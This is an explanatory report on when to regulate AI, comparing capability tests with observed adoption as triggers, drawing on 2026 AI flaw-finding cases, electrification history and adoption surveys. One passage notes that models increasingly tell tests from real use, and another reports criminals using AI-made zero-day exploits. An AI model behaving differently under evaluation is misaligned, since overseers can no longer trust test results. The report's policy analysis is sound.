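# Capability Evaluations or Observed Diffusion as Triggers for AI Governance

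## What a governance trigger is and why timing matters

A governance trigger is a rule, set in advance, that starts a specified action when an indicator crosses a specified level. For example, a city might bar cars from its centre whenever air pollution passes a set concentration. For artificial intelligence, the indicator can come from tests of what a model can do, or from observation of how widely people use AI and with what consequences. Tests provide evidence early, sometimes before anyone outside the developer has used the model, while observation takes longer but covers what has actually happened. Much of the disagreement about when to regulate AI is about which kind of evidence a government should act on.

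### One capability, from test to effect

Finding security flaws in software is a convenient case because most of the sequence happened within 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published by the AI developer Anthropic on 7 April, reported that the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

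Anthropic did not make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. On 6 October it opened a wider, three-tier access programme for security professionals who qualify.

Criminals had started well before then. On 11 May, 34 days after the Glasswing announcement, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit (working attack code for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had produced. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group had found a way round two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool and planned to use it on a mass scale, though the group's implementation errors probably interfered. Mythos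 Preview was open only to selected organisations at the time, so the group was presumably using another model, which a rule that applied only to Mythos Preview would not have covered.

The effects then began to appear in statistics. By late July, the year's count of newly discovered flaws was on course to roughly double, according to Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026 as It Did in 2025* (2026). On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 17.6 a month compared with 10.6.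 AI is not the only influence on these totals, and a handful of vendors account for many of the disclosures. Wide use is the hardest stage to put a date on, because these figures count flaws rather than the people and programs looking for them.

A rule could have taken effect at the test result, the decision to widen access, the first confirmed hostile use, some measured level of use, or the doubling of monthly disclosures. The test result was announced 176 days before Google's September figures.

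### The parts of a trigger

The indicator is what someone measures, the level is the value that matters, and the action is what starts when the indicator reaches that level. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, describes risk thresholds in similar terms, as quantitative or qualitative limits that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk and trigger specific measures when a system exceeds them. These limits can combine capability, impact, computing power and reach.

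A complete trigger also needs a condition for lifting the action. Without one, a measure that a government adopts on thin early evidence stays in force by default, regardless of later evidence.

The restriction on Mythos Preview had most of these parts. The indicator was skill at finding and exploiting flaws, the action was limited access, and Anthropic tied wider release to progress on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. But Anthropic cited no preset level in its announcement and made the decision itself, so the restriction was a judgement about a test result and not quite a governance trigger.

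A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do under set conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A capability trigger relies on such a test, or on a stand-in for capability such as the computing power that went into training. A diffusion trigger relies on what people observe in society. It is an adoption trigger if it depends on use, such as the number of users or the share of firms using AI, and an impact trigger if it depends on effects, such as unemployment or recorded incidents. For software flaws, a capability trigger might restrict access to any model that can break into a major browser unaided. An adoption trigger might require audits once a fifth of software firms let AI agents change their code, and an impact trigger might release emergency funds for repairs once attackers exploit more than 20 flaws a month. (These levels are invented for illustration.)

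Deployment means making a capability available to users, while diffusion is the spread of actual use through people, firms and institutions, including the changes they make to use a technology well. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, point to the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example supports their distinction, but it also shows that changing a product's default setting can end a long delay.

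Counting users can also overstate how widely AI is used for a particular task. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. If a trigger for diagnostic AI had been set to go off when half of all doctors used AI for any purpose, dictation would have set it off.

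### Four stages between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to social effect into four stages. First, new methods give models new capabilities. Developers then turn these capabilities into products. Next, individuals and firms start to use the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organisations, laws and norms adapt to the technology. The first two stages belong to development and the last two to diffusion. Narayanan's slide presentation of the argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, pairs each stage with a way of measuring it and with things that slow it down. Each measure suits a different type of trigger, as the last column of the table shows.

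| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it | Trigger it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas | Capability |
| Products | AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps its users | The gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably | Capability, under more realistic conditions |
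| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety | Adoption |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Impact |

The model implies that a result at one stage is weak evidence about the next. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which an AI model can pass, though lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many parties to coordinate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear.

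### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the problem of when to act on a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that the effects exist or are coming while they can still change the technology. Early on, people can change it but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

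His example, which Croy (1996) discusses in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems of air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time anyone could see those effects, other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, observes that political constituencies also form around a technology and obstruct control because they have an interest in keeping it.

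Collingridge still saw some hope of control, and he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. Setting a condition for lifting a trigger applies that advice in a modest way. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that nobody can work out how much to spend on it without the predictions that Collingridge rules out. He argues instead that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was fairly new in 1990, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. The consequences of automated flaw-finding are arguably also easier to forecast, since security agencies already know a good deal about what attackers do with flaws.

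Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. Collingridge worried about technology becoming too entrenched to change, and the same can happen to policy. But if policymakers wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues also note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Policymakers can partly address the dilemma by first adopting measures that produce evidence, such as required safety evaluations and incident reporting, which several jurisdictions have begun to introduce.

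### The case for each kind of trigger

The argument for acting on capability starts from that difference in pace. A government that waits for measured harm may still be drafting its law when the harm is widespread. A test result can arrive while one developer controls the model and can still restrict it. That opportunity does not last. Anthropic wrote of its own model's skills that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can recall it. A few users are also enough to cause some harms. On this view, uncertainty about uptake does not justify delay, because governments can lift an unnecessary precaution but cannot undo some harms.

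The argument for waiting starts from the gap between what AI can do and the effects it has. On this view, AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to spread. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They distinguish capability, which is skill at set tasks, from power, which is the ability to change the world, and argue that people decide how much power a system gets. Rules written early would also depend on forecasts of social effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much less reliable than forecasts of the technology. They noted that, as of September 2025, the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised,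 while harms from companion chatbots had surprised most observers. They would rather build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand, absorb and recover from harm from any source. Despite their doubts about capability milestones, they want early warning of one, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems.

### The facts on which the choice turns

Warning time is the time between an indicator crossing its threshold and serious harm occurring. Response time is the time a government needs to notice a signal, decide, legislate and put a measure into effect. For a trigger to prevent a harm, the warning time has to be longer than the response time. Writing the rule in advance shortens the response time without changing the warning time, because most of the deciding and legislating is already done when the signal arrives. This is the main practical reason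 to have triggers.

The faster a technology spreads, the less warning a diffusion trigger gives. The usual measure of this speed is the adoption lag, the time between a technology's first availability and its use at a stated level. A lag of decades leaves time to watch and then legislate, but a lag of two or three years may not. For a capability trigger, the more relevant interval is the adaptation buffer, the time between the first model with a given capability and the wide availability of that capability. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such a buffer to repair software before other models caught up.

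The route to harm matters as much as the speed. Mass unemployment would require many employers to change how they work, so surveys of firms should detect some of the change before it happened. A cyberattack requires only one competent group. Early in 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Greig reports that one group was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more within seven. An adoption survey would not have detected these attacks that week.

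Each signal can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test performance does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and they report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Impact data depend heavily on what people choose to count. A trigger tied to a doubling of monthly disclosures since January would have gone off by August 2026. But Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported at the end of July that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had found, so a trigger tied to that share would probably not have gone off. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck judged that AI was, for now, helping vulnerability research more than exploitation.

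## How long electricity, computing and other technologies took to spread

People who expect AI to take decades to change the economy usually cite electricity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and within a year a motor was probably driving machinery in a factory, but productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until after the First World War. The economic historian Paul David drew the parallel with computers at the end of the 1980s. Whether the parallel extends to AI depends on what caused the delay. Some of the causes involved steel shafts and power stations, and others involved the difficulty of reorganising work.

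### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Until the late nineteenth century, most factories ran all their machines from a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts ran from these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. All the shafts and belts turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

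The first large electric motors replaced the steam engine. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the old shafts and drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but it still distributed that power in the same way.

Group drive, in which each group of machines had a short shaft and its own motor, spread from the 1890s. An early example was General Electric's works in Schenectady, where 43 motors turned almost a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while the others ran and put workshops in separate wings. Factories typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even the largest of these savings cut the cost of a product by less than 1%.

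Unit drive put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, and it usually cost somewhat more to install. The benefit came from removing the shafts, which allowed manufacturers to arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, let in more light and add a department without having to rehang shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker was speaking to engineers who favoured the new method, so the average factory probably gained less.

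Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, did not become the most common form of electric drive until after the First World War. Manufacturers had designed their machine tools for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product line for individual motors. Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909 factories still generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and this changed only with the growth of large utilities. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that much of the delay arose because replacing a working factory was unprofitable. Firms got the full benefit of unit drive mainly when they built new plants, which the investment climate of the 1920s encouraged.

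Devine's earlier report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), gives the figures from which the following table comes.

| Year | Share of power for factory machinery from electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
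| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a quarter to more than half, while output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next decade output per hour rose by 72%. The motors' share was a poor guide to this change because a motor turning an old line shaft counted the same as one mounted on a lathe. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on how many motors were used in each way, so Devine had to use engineering debates, machine designs and the growth of the utilities to date the rise of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor.

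Electricity was not the only cause of the surge in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. But mass immigration from Europe had also ended. Industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

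British factories were electrifying in a much weaker economy, so they offer a partial check on the American experience. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing also rose, from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, but the increase was far smaller than in the United States. David and Wright suggest that management experience and schooling help to explain why American firms gained more from the same technology.

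### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, answered that there was a precedent for this. He had already pointed out in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, which generate electric current.

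How far computing had spread by the 1980s depends on the measure. In 1984, 25% of employed American adults used a computer at work, according to official figures compiled in Esposito and Zhang's *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026). But computers and other office machines supplied only 1.5% of the services that American businesses drew from their durable equipment in 1979, and still only 13.8% in 1990. David and Wright judge that computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories at the start of the century, when electricity had not yet produced a productivity surge either.

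American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, almost two decades after the first mass-market personal computers, and slowed again in the mid-2000s. The delay was shorter than for electricity, but still long for a technology that a quarter of workers were using by 1984.

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. A firm that buys computers also has to train people, redesign procedures and reorganise departments. These are investments, but national accounts mostly leave them out. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this effect the "productivity J-curve".

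Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign its work. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees have created something valuable that the statistics don't count. If the redesign later raises output to 120 units, measured productivity jumps by a third, and part of that jump is a return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips below its true path and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

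The capital column in the electrification table looks like such a curve, falling for forty years and then recovering sharply, but electrification cannot explain most of the fall. By 1899, when motors supplied only 5% of the power, the index had already lost 30 of the 51 points it would eventually lose.

The J-curve is also hard to test while a technology is new. It predicts weak early productivity figures for an important technology, but a technology that achieves nothing would produce weak figures too. Esposito and Zhang run into a similar problem with AI and employment. In their model, a gradual gain in efficiency changes payroll data so little that nobody could yet distinguish it from no effect. An impact trigger based on productivity statistics would therefore be of little use in the early years, when those statistics might even move in the wrong direction.

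### Lags across countries

Two technologies, studied mostly in one country, are weak evidence for a general rule. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

For most countries and periods, nobody surveyed who had adopted what. The economists instead used quantities such as the tonnage of steam and motor ships or the number of telephones, and inferred the date of arrival from the shape of the growth curve. Comin and Hobijn (2008) set out the method in a draft of the same paper. In simplified form, their equation is:

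log(use) = a + b × t + c × log(t − T) + terms for national income

Here *t* is the current year and *T* is the year the technology arrived in the country. The term with *T* adds *c*/(*t* − *T*) to annual growth, which is *c*/5 five years after arrival but only *c*/50 after fifty years. Growth is therefore fast at first and then levels off, so a country whose growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. The constant *a* reflects, among other things, how intensively the country uses the technology, and is not used to estimate *T*. Comin and Hobijn estimated *b* and *c* from American data, which they considered the most reliable, and applied them to every other country.

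The method dates the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

These lags measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, not how long it then took to reach most of the people or firms there. The 45-year average is therefore a poor guide to how fast an invention spreads within one rich economy.

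The individual estimates are also rough. In the 2008 draft, 1,278 combinations of technology and country had enough data, and 836 of them gave plausible and precise results. Another 394 implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. The usable estimates averaged 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, and differences between countries explained 18%. Newer technologies arrived sooner throughout the two centuries, so the acceleration began long before digital technology.

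Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how intensively each country used them. In their model, a late arrival shifts a country's growth curve sideways, while less intensive use shifts it down. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Differences in arrival times account for a significant part of the growth in the income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity of use account for its growth in the twentieth.

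*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), by economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends earlier research and finds an average adoption lag of 41 years across 31 technologies. The lag averaged 51 years for the telephone, 49 for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Across all 31, developing economies used a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, and for cars only about a quarter as intensively. If AI follows this pattern, the date it becomes available in a country will be a poor indicator of how much that country's economy depends on it.

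### How long did electricity take?

The length of an adoption lag depends on the starting date, the level of adoption chosen as the endpoint, and the country. The table below gives several lags for electricity. The factory dates come from Devine, and the date for half of factory power is interpolated between the 1909 and 1919 figures. Esposito and Zhang start later, with the Niagara transmission line of 1896, which they treat as electricity's first usable product. The date for homes also comes from their figures. The dates for other countries come from Fink and colleagues, who have usable estimates for electricity in 73 countries.

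| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edison sells electric power, 1882 | A motor drives factory machinery, 1883 | 1 year |
| Niagara transmission line, 1896 | Motors supply half of US factory power, about 1918 | 22 years |
| Edison sells electric power, 1882 | Motors supply half of US factory power, about 1918 | 36 years |
| A generator powers a motor, 1873 | Motors supply half of US factory power, about 1918 | 45 years |
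| Edison sells electric power, 1882 | US manufacturing productivity begins to surge, 1919 | 37 years |
| Edison sells electric power, 1882 | About two-fifths of US homes have electric service, about 1922 | 40 years |
| Edison sells electric power, 1882 | Electricity arrives in the median country, 1936 | 54 years |
| Edison sells electric power, 1882 | Electricity has arrived in nine countries out of ten, 1953 | 71 years |

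Several start and end points are defensible, so a claim that electricity took forty years to spread means little unless we know which ones were used. Someone could make AI's spread look unusually fast by counting electricity's years from the first motor and AI's from the first popular chatbot, or make it look slower by counting AI's from the research of the 1950s.

The adoption level at which a trigger is set also determines how much warning it gives. Electric motors supplied 5% of factory power in 1899, so a trigger set at that level would have gone off about twenty years before the productivity surge, compared with about one year for a trigger set at 50%.

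The same choices affect the short lags of recent technologies. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives an average lag of 37 years. Battery cars were on sale around 1900, and counting from then would give a lag of well over a century. For 4G mobile networks, they count from the first commercial launch in 2009 and include everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. Both choices shorten the average lag, which is two years. The internet and the personal computer are better evidence of acceleration, because their figures measure something closer to use.

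### What carries over to AI

The historical sample is small and includes only successful technologies. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri before them, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, which excludes supersonic passenger flight, for example. Such a sample can show how long successful technologies took to arrive, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

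The evidence on productivity is even more limited, because the argument rests mainly on electricity and computing. David and Wright compared these two technologies in detail and warned that the similarity between the two growth curves could be a coincidence. They also argued that nobody can predict a technology's path from an earlier one's, because it depends on business and policy decisions not yet made.

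The trend towards shorter lags is better established. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, or by two-thirds over a century. If their fitted line continued, a technology invented in 2022 would have a lag of about eight years. That figure deserves little trust, because their separate lines for advanced and developing economies cross at around 1980 and imply that, by 2022, advanced economies would adopt after ten years and developing ones after eight. The trend is good evidence that 45 years is too long an estimate for a new technology, but it doesn't provide a reliable alternative.

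AI also needs less new equipment on the user's side. The spread of electricity depended on new power stations, transmission lines and machine tools designed for motors. Most people and firms can reach AI through the internet connections, phones and computers they already have. The internet had a similar advantage, since many offices already had computers and telephone lines. The share of employed Americans who used it at work rose from 16% in 1997 to 42% in 2001, according to Esposito and Zhang, while computer use at work took from 1984 to 1993 to rise from 25% to 46%. By their count, generative AI has spread roughly as fast as the internet did. History therefore gives little reason to expect that people will take decades to start using AI.

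Those who expect slow effects can accept all of this, because their argument is mainly about what happens after people start using a technology. The largest gains from electric motors came from rearranging factories, which most firms did only well after motors had become common. Computers are an even better example. They needed no new building, and many workers had one by the mid-1980s, yet the productivity gains took another decade. David and Wright suggest that the personal computer's generality partly explains the delay, since firms had to adapt it to each task. Users of a general-purpose chatbot have to do much the same work.

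AI researchers also seem to expect a long gap between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but that labour would not be fully automated until 2116. The later date is weak support for the slow view and not much use for setting the date of a law, because a survey just one year earlier had put it at 2164, and changes in how a survey frames the question can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

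Reorganisation can also happen without old firms changing, because new firms can start out working differently. Devine notes that utilities found it easier to sell electric drive to firms building new plants than to firms that already generated their own power. Something similar happened with computers. According to Esposito and Zhang, firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later accounted for 42% of American payroll employment by 1998. Replacing old firms with new ones therefore has a large effect, but in that case it took twenty years.

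Copying an established technology is faster than pioneering it. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright explain that a later adopter can take up a developed system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If a few firms work out how to organise themselves around AI, others may be able to copy them in much less time.

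AI might also do part of the reorganising needed to adopt it. People had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, but AI agents can already write much of the software that connects them to a firm's existing systems. They cannot settle who in the firm loses a department or persuade a regulator to accept a new procedure, and those steps may take as long as before. We cannot estimate from the history of electricity or computing how much time the technical help will save.

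## How fast AI is being adopted

In the second quarter of 2026, 62% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. According to the same survey, workers used it during only about 6% of their working hours. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is spreading quickly is about which figure matters more, and the choice between them also determines when an adoption trigger is met.

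### People and working hours

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024. Their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* counts anyone who uses generative AI for any purpose, however rarely. A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, covers employed people who use it for their job. The last three rows of the table come from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

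| Measure | Q3 2024 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Assuming AI users work the same hours as everyone else, people who used AI for work in a given week used it for about 14.5% of their work hours in 2024 and about 16% in 2026. The 2026 share is a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Roughly three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users, and the rest from people using AI more.

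The respondents belong to a commercial online panel, so they might be unusually keen on AI. However, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey closely matches government data on earnings, industries and working from home. The survey's figure for ChatGPT use also agrees with one from a survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access.

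Gallup got a lower figure for regular use. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that half of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI in their job at some point in the year, but only 28% used it daily or weekly. Two large surveys a few months apart differ by about eleven points on weekly use at work, as much as the tracker's figure rose in almost two years.

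Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Which tasks people use it for

Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation, taken from an official US database. Workers marked the tasks they did, then those they regularly used generative AI for. The analysis covers 13,920 employed people surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026.

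Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but only one occupation in six passed 70%, and no task passed that level. A shorter St. Louis Fed version of the study adds that, in less than 3% of tasks, at least half of the workers who did the task used AI for it. People who do nearly the same work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI. Experience with AI seems to be one reason, since people who have used it for longer use it for more tasks. If that is right, existing users will use AI for more tasks even if few new people start.

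The study also compared actual use with "exposure scores", which are researchers' estimates of how much AI could affect jobs and tasks. Each set of scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use between occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. Workers with a lot of autonomy used it more. Estimates of what AI could do in a job are therefore a rough guide to whether people in that job use it.

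AI companies' chat logs are much larger records of use, but they usually don't show a user's occupation. Software that sorts OpenAI's chats into official task categories puts more than 15% of them under editing documents, a task listed only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Most of those users were presumably editing as part of some other task, such as preparing a legal document. Bick and colleagues compared the task shares from the survey and from three companies' logs, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two sources. A regulator would need to survey lawyers to find out how many of them used AI for legal drafting.

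### Firms and payments

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) of 9 April, the sample contains about 1.2 million businesses in six panels. Each panel answers every twelve weeks, so the bureau can publish new figures every two weeks.

In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 about 10% did, as economist Alex Tabarrok notes in *AI and Employment* (2026). The US Census Bureau then widened the question to AI use in any business function, including simple tasks such as drafting emails. The health-care consultancy Kent Applied compiles the bureau's data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which gives 17.3% for the first survey with the new wording and 24.6% for the two weeks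 to 4 October 2026.

The new wording therefore raised the figure by about seven points at once, as much as it grew over the following eleven months. A trigger set at 15% of firms would have gone off in November 2025 because the questionnaire changed.

Growth under the new wording was slow at first. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a rate between 17% and 20% from December to early May. The rate rose by about 2.5 points between November and May, then by almost five points in the next five months. In the surveys up to May, at most 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, which was a slight underestimate.

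The series may have another break. On 19 October the bureau began asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", which it said was formerly called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traced the change to a presidential order. In December, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the share of businesses unsure whether they used the technology had since risen to 13.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

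Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys up to early October and got 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine. Use also varies by industry, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 39.7% for the information sector in May and about 14% for retail. The national rate counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census researchers, weights firms by employment instead, which raises the rate for last winter from 18% to 32%.

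Other weights and survey questions give even higher figures. A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note put adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, based on the Census survey. Brown (2026) explains in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* that the note presented this alongside two other figures from the same weeks. About 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, and about 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that used AI. The 78% figure counts a company's entire staff even if only one department uses AI.

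A high adoption rate can coincide with light use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. The payments company Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in Ramp's sample had adopted AI by this measure in September 2026. This is more than twice the Census figure, but the sample includes only firms whose transactions Ramp can see, and they may not represent American businesses as a whole. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported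 regular AI use at their organisation. Those respondents may not be representative either, since more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

Use is also unequal among firms that pay. *From assistance to execution* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the top 10% of OpenAI's business customers generate 8.3 times as many output tokens (fragments of text) per active user as typical ones. The gap is widening, and the heaviest users are also adopting features that connect AI agents to a company's documents and tools. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells the features. An agent working alone also produces far more text than a person chatting, so the ratio reflects the type of use more than its value.

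### Is AI spreading faster than the computer did?

Esposito and Zhang count the years since each technology's first usable product: 1896 for electricity, 1977 for personal computers, 1995 for the internet and February 2019 for generative AI, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. By years five and six, 39 to 45% of American adults used generative AI. The share of households with internet access reached that level in year five. Personal computers at home took 22 years to reach it, and electric service took 26.

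Both economists work at micro1, an AI data company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. However, they measure adoption from the release of GPT-2, which makes it look slower. Few people outside research had a use for GPT-2, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. AI reached 45% of adults less than two years after that.

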